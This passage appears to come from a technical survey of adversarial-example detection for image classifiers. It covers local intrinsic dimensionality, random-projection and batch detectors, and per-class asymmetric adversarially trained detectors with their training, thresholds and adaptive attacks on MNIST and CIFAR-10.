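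They also defeated the detector of Yu and colleagues, using an attack designed specifically for it. So some images fool the classifier but, like clean images, keep their label under noise and lose it after a few gradient steps. The conflict between the two tests only made such images hard to find with one particular loss. An adversarial example is not by definition close to a decision boundary, and how close it is depends on when the attack stopped and what loss it optimized.

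The logit-matching attack may be weaker against adversarially trained classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarial training makes it hard to change an image so that its logits match those of another class. They leave open how well Roth's test would work on such a classifier.

### Three meanings of "subspace"

Research on the space around attacked images uses "subspace" in three ways. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri use it to mean a decision region. Their per-class detectors rely on a difference between the attacked and clean images in such a region.

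Ma and colleagues use "adversarial subspace" to mean something much smaller, a connected region around one adversarial example in which every point misleads the classifier in a similar way. They claim that these regions have more dimensions than those where clean data lie.

The third meaning is closest to the one in linear algebra. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, compress the classifier's inner activations into random spaces with far fewer dimensions. They claim that the class an attacked image resembles changes from one space to another, while a clean image keeps resembling the same class.

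None of these claims is the boundary hypothesis, and evidence for one does not carry over to another.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The volume of a ball grows with its radius at a rate that depends on the dimension. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 8 in three. If data points fill a space evenly, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows in the same way, so counting neighbours reveals the dimension. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the input x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

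$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

In practice F is unknown, and Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input and its k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. With neighbours at 3.2, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 10.5. The second input has no close neighbours but several at almost the same distance, which is typical of points in high-dimensional spaces.

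Ma and colleagues expect attacked images to have high values because clean images vary in relatively few ways, while an attack may alter every pixel and push the image off the surface where clean images lie. Its nearest neighbours then come from several parts of the data. The estimate uses only distances to clean images, so it measures how clean data are arranged around the suspect image and is only indirect evidence about the pocket itself.

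At every layer of the classifier, the detector computes an estimate from the input's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images. A logistic regression then combines the estimates. It is trained on clean images, attacked images, and images with random noise of the same size as the attack. The noisy images are included so that it does not learn to reject noise in general.

On CIFAR-10, the LID detector had an AUC of 0.99 on Carlini and Wagner's attack, 0.82 on a single-step attack, 0.83 on the iterative attack that stopped early, and nearly 1.00 on the 50-step version. It did well both on images that barely cross a boundary and on images far beyond one, so LID does not simply measure distance to the boundary. When trained on the single-step attack alone, the detector had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other attacks.

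Ma and colleagues also added the LID estimate to the loss of Carlini and Wagner's attack. When the detector used one layer, the attack failed to find any valid adversarial example for 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, and when it used all layers, the detector caught every attack. These results look more like a fault in the attack than the evidence of robustness the group took them for. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image, so it should have succeeded eventually. The combined loss was probably too hard to optimise.

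### Random projections

Drenkow and colleagues tested the LID detector with no attacked images to train on. They replaced its logistic regression with a method that learns only from clean images. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the AUC under PGD was 0.53, close to guessing, and ten times as much clean data did not improve it. Ma's detector apparently needed examples of attacks to learn which differences in LID mattered.

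Their own detector uses clean images only. It averages the classifier's inner activations over clean images of each class, which gives one prototype per class. For a new image it then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the image's activations at the layer before the output, a list of 512 numbers.
2. Multiply them by a random matrix to compress them to 16 numbers, and compress each prototype with the same matrix.
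3. Note which prototype is nearest.
4. Repeat with seven other random matrices.
5. Reject the image if too few of the eight results agree.

Random compression roughly preserves distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). Moderate distortion will not change which prototype is nearest to an image's activations if the two nearest are at distances 5 and 12, but it often will if they are at 5 and 5.2. Drenkow and colleagues explain the disagreement between projections differently. They argue that an attack alters only some of the features the classifier uses, and that each projection weights those features differently. But an image about equally close to two prototypes would produce the same disagreement, so the detector may partly be measuring closeness to a boundary among the activations.

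On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.96 under untargeted PGD and 0.86 when the attacker aimed for a randomly chosen label. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 0.76 under untargeted PGD. The attackers in these tests knew the classifier but ignored the detector. Drenkow and colleagues consider it an advantage that the final vote has no usable gradient, but an attacker can replace such a step with a smooth approximation. An attack could also copy the inner activations of a clean image from another class, a method Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors.

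### Boundary closeness in whole batches

The batch test by Zhou and colleagues brings the boundary hypothesis back through its noise measure, which rests on the idea that features are less stable near a boundary. For each image x they add K samples of Gaussian noise δ, compute the classifier's features f each time, and record how the features vary together:

$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f(x+\delta_i)-\bar f_x\big)\big(f(x+\delta_i)-\bar f_x\big)^{\top},$$

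where the bar marks the average over the K samples. The test compares these matrices between a suspect batch and a clean one. It then combines the result with its measure of feature spread. The separate results on CIFAR-10, with PGD at 4/255 and false alarms held to 5%, show how much each measure contributes:

| Share of batches flagged | Noise response alone | Feature spread alone | Both combined |
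|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images, ordinary PGD | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 images, adaptive attack | 39% | 19% | 82% |
| 50 images, adaptive attack | 91% | 61% | 100% |
| 50 images, 80% of them clean, ordinary PGD | 7% | 78% | 35% |

Feature spread provides nearly all the detection power against ordinary PGD. In a batch of mostly clean images, the noise response flags little more than the 5% expected by chance, and combining it with feature spread works worse than using feature spread alone. The noise response is more useful against adaptive attacks. When each attack tried to suppress the measure it faced, the noise response lost much less of its power than feature spread did. Suppressing both together was harder still, much as Yu and colleagues had found with their two tests.

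The adaptive attack kept the standard classification loss and added a penalty for being detectable. The classification loss produces the abnormal confidence that let Roth's test detect PGD. An attack that matched the logits or features of clean images might lower the detection rates further. The test also flags any difference in the features it measures, so a batch of unaltered photographs from an unfamiliar source can trigger it.

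## One detector per predicted class, trained against attacks on one side

An informed attacker can often avoid side effects of an attack, such as unusual pixel patterns and closeness to a decision boundary. Yin and colleagues base their detectors on the mismatch between an image's content and its predicted class, which any successful small change produces. If an altered photograph of a dog makes the classifier answer "cat", the image lies in the classifier's cat region but still shows a dog. An input labelled "cat" therefore shows either a real cat or something else, and a network that recognises cats reliably enough could distinguish the two.

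### Splitting detection by predicted class

A detector that receives only the image cannot use this mismatch, because the image is an ordinary picture of a dog. The detector also needs the classifier's answer, which Yin and colleagues provide through the choice of detector. They train K detectors, d₁ to d_K, one for each class. The base classifier f labels the input, and the system passes the input only to the detector for that label. Its output d_k(x) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the input is a clean member of class k. In the basic version, the system rejects the input if the output is 1/2 or less.

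To justify training the detectors separately, the group counts correct decisions. Let D be a set of clean images and D′ a set of adversarial examples made from them. The classifier's decision regions divide both sets. Write D_k for the clean images that f labels k, and D′_k for the adversarial examples that f labels k. The share of correct decisions is then

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\#\{x\in D_k : d_k(x)>\tfrac12\}+\#\{x\in D'_k : d_k(x)\le\tfrac12\}\Big)}{|D|+|D'|}.$$

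Each term of the sum involves one detector, so the total is highest when every detector does as well as possible in its own region. This holds because every input goes to exactly one detector, so changing the cat detector cannot affect the decision on an input labelled "dog". Yin and colleagues instead give the independence of the detectors' errors as the reason, but statistical independence isn't needed, and two detectors may well fail on similar photographs.

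The sum treats the adversarial examples as fixed, but a real attacker who accepts any wrong label can steer images toward the region with the weakest detector. Averaging over regions obscures that weakness.

### From fixed attacks to the worst case

The simplest way to train d_k is on a fixed set of adversarial examples:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D'_k}\big[L(d_k(x),0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\big[L(d_k(x),1)\big].$$

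Here θ_k denotes the detector's parameters. The loss L(d, 1) = −log d is small when the detector accepts the input, and L(d, 0) = −log(1 − d) is small when the detector rejects it. Each region's detector is trained the way Gong and colleagues trained their single detector, and the method has the same weakness against new attacks.

*Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) combines the split by predicted class with this fixed kind of training. Instead of the image, its detectors take as input a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each of several edited copies of the image. Each entry records whether the classifier gives that copy the same label as the original. The attacker does not know about the detector, so the results do not show how well the design would work against one who does.

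Yin and colleagues instead followed Mądry and colleagues and put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\setminus k}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S,\; f(x+\delta)=k} L(d_k(x+\delta),0)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\big[L(d_k(x),1)\big].$$

S is the set of changes within the perturbation limit, and D_{∖k} contains the clean images that neither belong to class k nor get the label k. For each of these images, the inner maximum is attained by the change that brings the detector closest to accepting the changed image. The restriction f(x + δ) = k is there because d_k only receives inputs that f labels k.

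This step assumes that the limit is large enough to push every image of another class into region k. If some image cannot be pushed there, the maximum is over an empty set and is undefined. The assumption is plausible for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which tiny changes can fool, but doubtful for an adversarially trained one, which still labels many attacked images correctly.

The restriction is also awkward to compute. PGD would have to climb the detector's loss while staying inside a region with a complicated border. Yin and colleagues therefore drop it, using the fact that a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller:

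$$\max_{\delta\in S,\; f(x+\delta)=k} L(d_k(x+\delta),0)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(d_k(x+\delta),0).$$

Training that makes the right-hand side small makes the left-hand side small too. It also no longer matters if some images can't reach region k, because the unrestricted maximum always has a value.

The drawback is that the detector now trains on inputs it would never receive. Suppose that, among changes to a dog image that make f label it "cat", the worst gives the cat detector a loss of 0.3, while the worst change of any kind gives a loss of 0.9 but leaves the label at "dog". Training concentrates on the second change, even though the system would never send that image to the cat detector. A network of limited size may therefore perform worse on the images that do reach it. Minimising an upper bound on the original loss does not in general find the detector with the smallest original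 loss.

The last step replaces the classifier's labels with true ones. Let X_k be the training images whose true class is k and X_{∖k} all the others. The final objective is

$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in X_{\setminus k}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(d_k(x+\delta),0)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_k}\big[L(d_k(x),1)\big].$$

Yin and colleagues argue that f can fit its training set so closely that predicted and true classes nearly coincide there. Replacing predicted classes with true ones then hardly changes the training data, but it changes how the detector should treat the classifier's mistakes. If f labels a clean image of a dog "cat", the cat detector should accept it under the earlier objective, as a clean member of the cat region, but reject it under the final one, as an image from another class.

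Such images are rare in training but not in use; the group's CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels about 5% of clean test images. Rejecting them is sensible because the system would otherwise return a wrong label, but a test that counts every rejected clean image as a false alarm penalises the detector for doing so. The detector now judges whether an image belongs to class k, so it may reject an image that hasn't been altered.

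The objective also no longer includes the classifier f. Neither the training images nor the attacks on them depend on f, so the same detectors can be used with any classifier that has the same classes. The detectors can also classify inputs without a separate classifier, which Yin and colleagues call generative detection.

### Why the attacks are one-sided

The method is called "asymmetric" because the in-class images always stay clean. Tramèr and colleagues restate the objective in terms of a single training image. For example, the dog detector receives an unaltered photograph of a dog and should give it a high score. Each of the other nine detectors receives a version of the photograph altered to score as high as possible on that detector, and should still give it a low score.

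This one-sided training matches what the system has to do under attack. The cat detector must reject an altered dog photograph labelled "cat". An altered dog photograph labelled "dog" does no harm if the dog detector accepts it, and the usual measure of robust accuracy with detection doesn't count a rejection as an error either. A detector therefore doesn't need to accept altered images of its own class. However, the training does not prevent attacks on availability, in which someone alters cat photographs until the cat detector rejects them.

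One-sided attacks also make the task easier. If both sides could move by ε, the detector could only succeed where images of different classes lie more than 2ε apart. If only the out-of-class images move, a distance of more than ε is enough.

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square by moving each pixel to 0.5. No classifier can label that square correctly, because it could have come from any digit, but a detector only has to reject it. Yin and colleagues trained ten detectors at this limit, and their AUCs ranged from 0.977 to 0.999 under PGD attacks with the same limit.

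Attacking only out-of-class images during training is less suitable if the detectors must also classify attacked images. The dog detector then has to score an attacked dog image higher than any other detector does, but it has never trained on attacked dog images. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) therefore tried attacking both in-class and out-of-class images, with a separate attack limit for each. For the one class tested, this made the detector better at separating attacked in-class images from attacked out-of-class images, but worse at separating clean ones.

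This one-sided training also has a use outside detection. According to Yin, Li and Rohde (2020), in *Analyzing and Improving Adversarial Training for Generative Modeling*, a model trained this way learns the support of the in-class data, which is the set of inputs where such data can occur. *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation* (2021) uses the same name, "asymmetric adversarial training", for an unrelated method of handling training data in which some classes are much rarer than others.

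### One round of training

The detector's last layer produces a raw score z_k, which can be any number, and the logistic function turns it into d_k = 1/(1 + e^(−z_k)). The loss on an out-of-class image rises whenever z_k rises, so attacking the detector simply means pushing up its raw score. One round of training for the cat detector goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images. Keep the cats and an equal number of images from other classes.
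2. Run PGD on each of the other images to raise the cat detector's score, staying within the limit. Leave the cats unaltered.
3. Compute the loss on the clean cats and the attacked other images.
4. Adjust the detector's parameters to reduce that loss.
5. Draw a new batch and attack the updated detector.

With one cat and one dog and invented scores, the losses come out like this:

| Image | Raw score | Detector output | Loss |
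|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Clean dog | −3.0 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| The same dog after PGD | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.474 |

The loss for this pair is 0.127 + 0.474 = 0.601. With the clean dog instead, it would be 0.176. The attack fails, since the output of 0.378 is below 1/2 and the detector would still reject the image, but the attacked dog dominates the update. For an out-of-class image, the slope of the loss with respect to the raw score equals the detector's output, so the attacked dog affects the update about eight times as strongly as the clean one would (0.378 against 0.047).

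Nine tenths of CIFAR-10 images are out-of-class for any given detector, so training on equal numbers from both sides keeps the detector from becoming biased towards rejection. A batch of 300 contains about 30 in-class images, and Yin and colleagues attacked 30 of the others. For MNIST they used 32 from each side.

The group started each CIFAR-10 detector from part of an ordinary classifier that had 95.0% accuracy on clean test images, then continued training it with attacks. For the cat detector, they copied the part that computes the "cat" logit, because it already gives high values to clean cats and low values to most other clean images. The method uses a trained classifier only for this starting point, and only to save time.

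| Detectors | Perturbation limit | PGD in training | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞, 0.3 or 0.5 | 100 steps of 0.01 | New small network |
| MNIST | L2, 2.5 | 100 steps of 0.1 | New small network |
| MNIST | L2, 5.0 | 200 steps of 0.1 | New small network |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 10 steps of 0.5/255 | Trained classifier |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 40 steps of 0.5/255 | Trained classifier |
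| ImageNet, dogs only | L∞, 0.02 | 40 steps of 0.001 | Trained classifier |

On MNIST, the group held back 10,000 training images to choose which checkpoint of each detector to keep. On CIFAR-10, they chose using the test images themselves, so they do not claim that the results carry over to new images. The CIFAR-10 figures therefore overstate the detectors' performance somewhat, by an unknown amount.

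### Step size

Yin and colleagues found that the PGD steps in training have to be small. They trained two versions of the CIFAR-10 airplane detector at a limit of 2/255, both with ten steps per attack. One used steps of 0.5 and the other steps of 1.0, on the 0–255 scale. The AUCs were:

| Test attack | Trained with steps of 0.5 | Trained with steps of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5 | 0.9866 | 0.9965 |
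| 40 steps of 0.1 | 0.9892 | 0.8848 |

The detector trained with large steps looks better on the first test, but on the second, it ranks attacked images above clean airplanes in 11.5% of pairs, up from 0.35%. The detector trained with steps of 0.5 performs about equally well on both tests.

With steps of 1.0, the detector separated the attacked training images perfectly in under a hundred rounds. Over the same period, its AUC on clean test images, which measures how well it tells clean airplanes from other clean pictures, dropped to about 0.95 and never recovered. The problem was probably that the detector had learned to recognise a regular pattern left by the large steps, as Gong's seems to have done with single-step attacks. Every out-of-class image in training carried that pattern, so the detector could identify those images without recognising airplanes.

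The clean AUC also shows that the attack was weak. Leaving an image unaltered is always within the limit, so a true worst-case attack must do at least as well as no attack. Here, other images outranked airplanes in about 5% of pairs when unaltered but in only 0.35% after ten steps of PGD, so the attack made them easier to reject. An attacked AUC above the clean one is a sign that PGD has failed, which makes comparing the two an easy check on this kind of detector.

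### Larger perturbation limits

A larger limit lets the attacker change each image more and makes training slower and less stable. Yin and colleagues compared airplane detectors trained at 2/255 and 8/255. At 2/255, training that started from the ordinary classifier produced a robust detector within a few thousand rounds, and the AUC on clean test images rose from 0.9971 to 0.9981. At 8/255, training had not converged after 20,000 rounds, and the clean AUC had fallen to 0.9909. The gap in performance between attacked training images and attacked test images was also wider at 8/255, which means the detector overfit more.

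All ten detectors did worse at the larger perturbation limit. Their mean AUC fell from 0.980 at 2/255 to 0.894 at 8/255, with training and testing at the same limit. The cat detector had the lowest AUC at both limits and the largest drop, from 0.950 to 0.789. An attacker who can pick any wrong label would choose "cat" whenever possible for that image.

Most of that drop comes from the stronger test attack. When the group tested the 8/255 airplane detector at 2/255, its AUC was 0.984, almost the same as the 0.987 of the detector trained at 2/255. Training at the larger limit lowered AUC on clean images by about three quarters of a percentage point, but it also made the detector represent its class better. Changes that strongly raise its score make a picture look like an airplane, whereas changes made in a comparable way to raise an ordinary classifier's "airplane" logit show no clear content.

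Yin later found the same trade-off with L2 limits. A larger training limit made the detector for one class more robust but worse on clean images. Yin settled on a training limit of 0.3 for detectors that would face attacks with a limit of 0.5. The detectors also overfitted, even with the smallest network tried. Larger networks were more robust, and so were detectors trained with AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to the training images. AutoAugment had not helped ordinary adversarial training.

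Larger images made training harder still. On a subset of ImageNet, Yin and colleagues trained a single detector, for dogs, starting from a trained 50-layer classifier's output for one breed. With perturbations limited to 0.02, about 5/255, its AUC stayed between 0.969 and 0.972 under six versions of PGD. Detectors trained at limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 never became robust. The group tested only the dog detector for robustness because they had limited computing power.

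### Memory, speed and training time

Ten detectors of the same design as the classifier take about ten times its memory. Running time depends on which part of the system predicts the class. If the base classifier does, each input passes through the classifier and one detector, so the time roughly doubles however many classes there are. If the detectors predict the class, each input must pass through all of them, which was about ten times slower than a single classifier on the group's hardware.

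Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoid the growth in memory by using a single verifier for all classes. Their method also needs one pass through each of two networks, but it stores only those two.

Training the detectors takes more computation than adversarially training a classifier because each detector needs its own attacks. With 30 attacked images for each of ten detectors and 40 PGD steps, updating all the detectors once takes 12,000 gradient computations on single images. Yin and colleagues timed one round of gradients for those 300 images at 1.85 seconds, compared with 0.68 seconds for the 128 images in a typical batch for an adversarially trained classifier. They conclude that training would take about 2.7 times as long. That estimate leaves out the time for updating parameters and assumes that all ten detectors fit on the hardware at once. It would also be higher with larger batches, which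 they concede are almost always preferable. With 128 attacked images per detector, each round would involve 1,280 images, ten times as many as for the classifier.

Smaller detectors need less computation. Yin used ten half-width 18-layer networks, which together are about as large as the single 50-layer robust classifier they were compared with. Together they classified 88.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.8% for the single classifier, and 72.3% of attacked images, compared with 70.2%. However, each detector trained for 2,000 passes over the data, and a problem with a thousand classes would still need a thousand detectors. Yin recommends the approach mainly for problems with few classes. More recently, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin et al., 2026) applied related training to 256×256 ImageNet images with a single model.

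### Why the objective gives no guarantee

In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, Yin and colleagues claimed a "performance guarantee" against attackers who stay within the perturbation limit. In the final version, they claim only that the method can withstand such attacks. The weaker wording is right because the objective could support a guarantee only if its inner maximum were computed exactly.

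Suppose the exact maximum of the cat detector's loss around a certain dog were 0.6. A loss below log 2, about 0.693, means an output below 1/2, so the detector would reject every version of that dog within the limit. This would be a proof for that one image. But PGD can fall short of the maximum:

$$L(d_k(x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}),0)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(d_k(x+\delta),0).$$

In the worked example, PGD found a change that gave the dog a raw score of −0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Another change within the limit might give a raw score of 1 and a loss of 1.313. The detector would accept that image, but the training loss would not show this because PGD did not find that change.

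The shortfall also invalidates the argument for dropping the restriction on f. The unrestricted maximum is an upper bound on the restricted maximum, which is the loss that matters, but PGD finds only a lower bound on the unrestricted maximum. The value that training reduces can therefore be smaller or larger than the restricted maximum, and reducing it no longer ensures that the restricted maximum falls. Even exact maxima on the training images would prove nothing about new images.

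PGD results on one MNIST detector, trained at an L2 limit of 5, varied widely with the step rule and the number and size of steps. Yin and colleagues first attacked it with 200 steps of 0.1, once following the normalised gradient and once using Adam, which adapts each step to earlier gradients. Attacked images outranked clean ones in 0.04% of pairs with the normalised gradient and 0.42% with Adam. With 2,000 steps of 0.05, the normalised gradient reached 0.76%, nineteen times its earlier result. All three rates are low, but the first attack missed most of the failures that the others found.

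The CIFAR-10 airplane detector varied much less. Its AUC at 8/255 was 0.9234 under the training attack, 0.9233 with ten random starts and 0.9203 with 500 steps instead of 40. This rules out the simplest problem, that the training attack stopped too early. But all three attacks follow the same gradient to raise the same raw score, so they could all miss a change that this gradient does not lead to.

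## Turning detector scores into a decision

Ten detectors produce ten scores, but the system has to return a single label or a rejection. Yin and colleagues tested two rules for getting from one to the other. In integrated detection, the arrangement described so far, the base classifier f names the class and that class's detector accepts or rejects the input. In generative detection, the detector with the highest score names the class, and the system rejects the input if even that score is low. With T for the rejection threshold on the raw scores z_k, the two rules are

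$$g_{\text{int}}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } z_{f(x)}(x)\ge T\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad g_{\text{gen}}(x)=\begin{cases} \arg\max_k z_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k z_k(x)\ge T\\ \bot & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### One photograph under both rules

This example uses a photograph of a dog, three attacked versions of it, and a threshold of −2. The scores below are invented, and the seven detectors not shown all score below −8.

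| Version | Classifier's label | Cat score | Dog score | Horse score | Integrated | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog | −7.0 | 2.0 | −8.0 | dog | dog |
| Attack A | cat | −2.5 | −1.0 | −6.0 | rejects | dog |
| Attack B | cat | −1.5 | −1.0 | −6.0 | cat | dog |
| Attack C | dog | −6.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | dog | horse |

Attack A fools the classifier into labeling a dog image "cat", but the cat detector's score stays below the threshold. Integrated detection therefore rejects the image, while generative detection, which doesn't use the classifier, still labels it correctly. Attack B also raises the cat score above the threshold, so integrated detection returns "cat". Generative detection is still right because the dog detector scores higher. Attack C doesn't fool the classifier but raises the horse score above the dog score, which defeats only generative detection.

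To get a wrong label accepted under the integrated rule, an attacker has to make the classifier predict a wrong class and raise that class's detector score to the threshold. Under the generative rule, the attacker still has to raise a wrong class's detector score to the threshold, but has to outscore the true class's detector instead of fooling the classifier. Whether outscoring the detector is harder than fooling the classifier depends on the classifier. Small changes to an image can make an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier predict almost any label, so fooling it is easy, and probably easier than outscoring the dog detector on a picture of a dog.

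At the same threshold, generative detection never rejects an input that integrated detection accepts, because the highest of the ten scores is at least as high as the score of the detector that the classifier picked. So for both rules to reject the same share of clean inputs, the generative threshold can be set at or above the integrated one.

### The assumption behind comparing scores

Nothing in the training makes one detector's scores comparable with another's. Yin and colleagues justify the comparison by treating each raw score as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density:

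$$p(x\mid k)=\frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{Z_k},$$

where Z_k is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. By Bayes' rule, the most probable class is the one with the highest value of z_k(x) − log Z_k + log p(k), where p(k) is how common the class is. If all classes are equally common and all the Z_k are equal, the last two terms make no difference and the highest raw score wins.

The first condition holds on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The second is an assumption, since nobody can compute Z_k for a network of this kind. If the horse detector's constant were e times the dog detector's, every horse score should be reduced by 1 before the comparison. In the example, that would make the horse score under attack C −1.5 and change the label back to "dog".

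The rule also makes sense without interpreting the scores as densities, because ten networks that each separate one class from the rest form a standard one-versus-rest classifier, which picks the class with the highest output. The detectors should also separate clean images, because the loss on the worst perturbed version of an image is at least as high as the loss on the clean image.

### Setting the threshold

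The basic cutoff of 1/2 corresponds to a raw score of 0. For the evaluation, Yin and colleagues varied a single threshold T, shared by all ten detectors, and recorded how the error rates changed. Generative detection accepted 95% of clean images at a threshold of 3.6 on MNIST and −5.0 on CIFAR-10.

The logistic function turns a score of 3.6 into an output of 0.973 and a score of −5.0 into an output of 0.007. On MNIST, the system can therefore require an output of 0.973 and still accept almost every clean digit. On CIFAR-10, one clean image in twenty scores below −5.0 on its best detector. To accept the rest, the system has to accept images that the detector rates as almost certainly not clean members of the class.

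During training, an attacked image with a raw score of −4 adds only 0.018 to the loss, and its effect on the detector's parameters is about 28 times weaker than that of an attacked image at 0. Training therefore does little to lower its score further, even though a threshold of −5.0 would accept the image as normal. Most of the training signal comes from attacked images that score around 0 or higher, while the CIFAR-10 system's decision threshold is well below 0.

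A higher threshold somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images. If the base classifier labels 95% of clean images correctly and the detectors reject 5% of all clean images, the share that still get a correct label is between 90%, if the classifier had labelled every rejected image correctly, and 95%, if it had mislabelled them all. A threshold low enough to reject nothing gives integrated detection the full clean accuracy of an ordinary classifier, but Yin and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 that it also gives a much higher error rate under attack.

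A shared threshold rejects a larger share of clean images in some classes than in others. One that rejects 5% of clean images overall could reject 20% of clean cats and 3.3% of the other clean images. An operator could instead set a threshold for each class, so that every detector rejects 5% of its own clean images. That would lower the threshold for the cat detector, which is already the weakest. Setting the thresholds to let through equal shares of attacks would raise it and reject even more cats.

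### Testing each detector alone

Yin and colleagues evaluated the detectors in two stages. In the first, they tested each detector separately. They attacked test images from the other nine classes to raise the detector's score, then measured the AUC for separating clean images of the detector's class from these attacked images. The attacks don't use the base classifier.

On MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, the AUC ran from 0.994 for the digit 9 to 0.9997 for the digit 1. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the results were much less even:

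| Detector | AUC | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.923 | Dog | 0.856 |
| Automobile | 0.955 | Frog | 0.907 |
| Bird | 0.839 | Horse | 0.928 |
| Cat | 0.789 | Ship | 0.955 |
| Deer | 0.849 | Truck | 0.937 |

Five of the six animal classes score lower than every vehicle class. An attacked image of something else ranks above a clean cat image in 21% of pairs, and above a clean automobile image in 4.5%. All ten values are probably a little high, because the researchers used the test images to choose the detectors.

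The detectors also performed fairly well against attacks that differed from those in training. The MNIST detector for the digit 0, trained at an L∞ limit of 0.3, still had an AUC of 0.994 at a limit of 0.5. Under an L2 limit of 5, its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.996 for a detector trained for that limit. On CIFAR-10, the airplane detector had an AUC of 0.981 under an L2 attack with a limit of 0.31. That limit is less than a fifth of the L2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value, so the attack was weaker than the one in training, and the result is weak evidence of robustness under other norms. On MNIST, restarting the attack from 50 random points lowered the AUC of the digit 0 detector trained at 0.5 only from 0.9983 to 0.9978.

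The only result for larger images is the dog detector's AUC of about 0.97. That test used Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that sorts images into a few broad categories. The L∞ limit was four times the one at which earlier work had shown a robust classifier on the same data. The test covers only the first stage, because a single detector doesn't produce ten scores to combine.

### Why good detectors can make a poor system

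Suppose there are only two detectors. The first gives every clean member of its class a score of 5 and every attacked image a score of 3. The second gives clean members 1 and attacked images −1. Each detector has an AUC of 1, but no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 2, for example, accepts every attack on the first detector and rejects every clean input to the second. If the two detectors receive equal numbers of images, the AUC of the pooled scores is 0.75. Separate thresholds of 4 and 0 would classify every image correctly in this example, but real scores overlap, so separate thresholds would still leave some errors.

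Even with ideal thresholds, the attacker can choose which wrong class to target. An image of a dog has nine wrong classes, and the attacker needs only one of the nine detectors to accept it. Suppose each detector, attacked on its own, would accept an altered version of 10% of dog images. If the failures were independent, 61% of dog images would have at least one version that gets through (1 − 0.9⁹). The figure would be 10% if all nine detectors failed on the same images, and 90% if they failed on entirely different ones. The AUC of a single detector does not measure how much their failures overlap.

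### Attacking the whole system

In the second stage, the group ran three kinds of attack on integrated detection. Each attack starts from a clean test image with true label y and stays within the perturbation limit.

The classifier attack is oblivious. It lowers the true class's logit relative to the highest other logit until the classifier misclassifies the image. On MNIST at 0.3, integrated detection caught all of these images.

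The detector attack ignores the classifier and raises the highest score among the nine wrong-class detectors:

$$\max_{x'}\;\max_{i\ne y} z_i(x').$$

The resulting image may get past a detector that the system never uses, because the classifier can still assign the right label or a third class.

The combined attack goes after both. Yin and colleagues first built it the way Carlini and Wagner had, by merging the classifier and the detectors into one function with an extra "attacked" class. The logit of that class is

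$$\Big(1-\max_{j\ne y} z_j(x')\Big)\cdot \max_j s_j(x'),$$

where s_j are the classifier's logits. With a best wrong-class detector score of −6 and a top logit of 8, it comes to 7 × 8 = 56, far above any ordinary class. The attack has to bring this number down. In practice it got stuck, with the classifier's highest wrong-class logit flipping between positive and negative while the detector scores stayed very low. The formula suggests why. The product also shrinks if the classifier's top logit moves towards zero, and an undefended classifier's logits are much easier to move than the scores of an adversarially trained detector.

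The second version avoids the product by working in two phases. While the classifier gives the right label, each step pushes it towards an error. Once it errs, each step raises the highest wrong-class detector score. If a later step restores the right label, the attack returns to the first phase. This version was by far the more effective of the two on MNIST, and it was the strongest attack on integrated detection on both datasets.

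Generative detection has no separate classifier to fool, so the group used the detector attack on it. When the group tested each rule against the strongest attack it had for that rule, generative detection did better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, Tramèr and colleagues report robust accuracy under the original attacks of 30% for integrated detection and 55% for generative detection. A stronger attack later reduced these figures.

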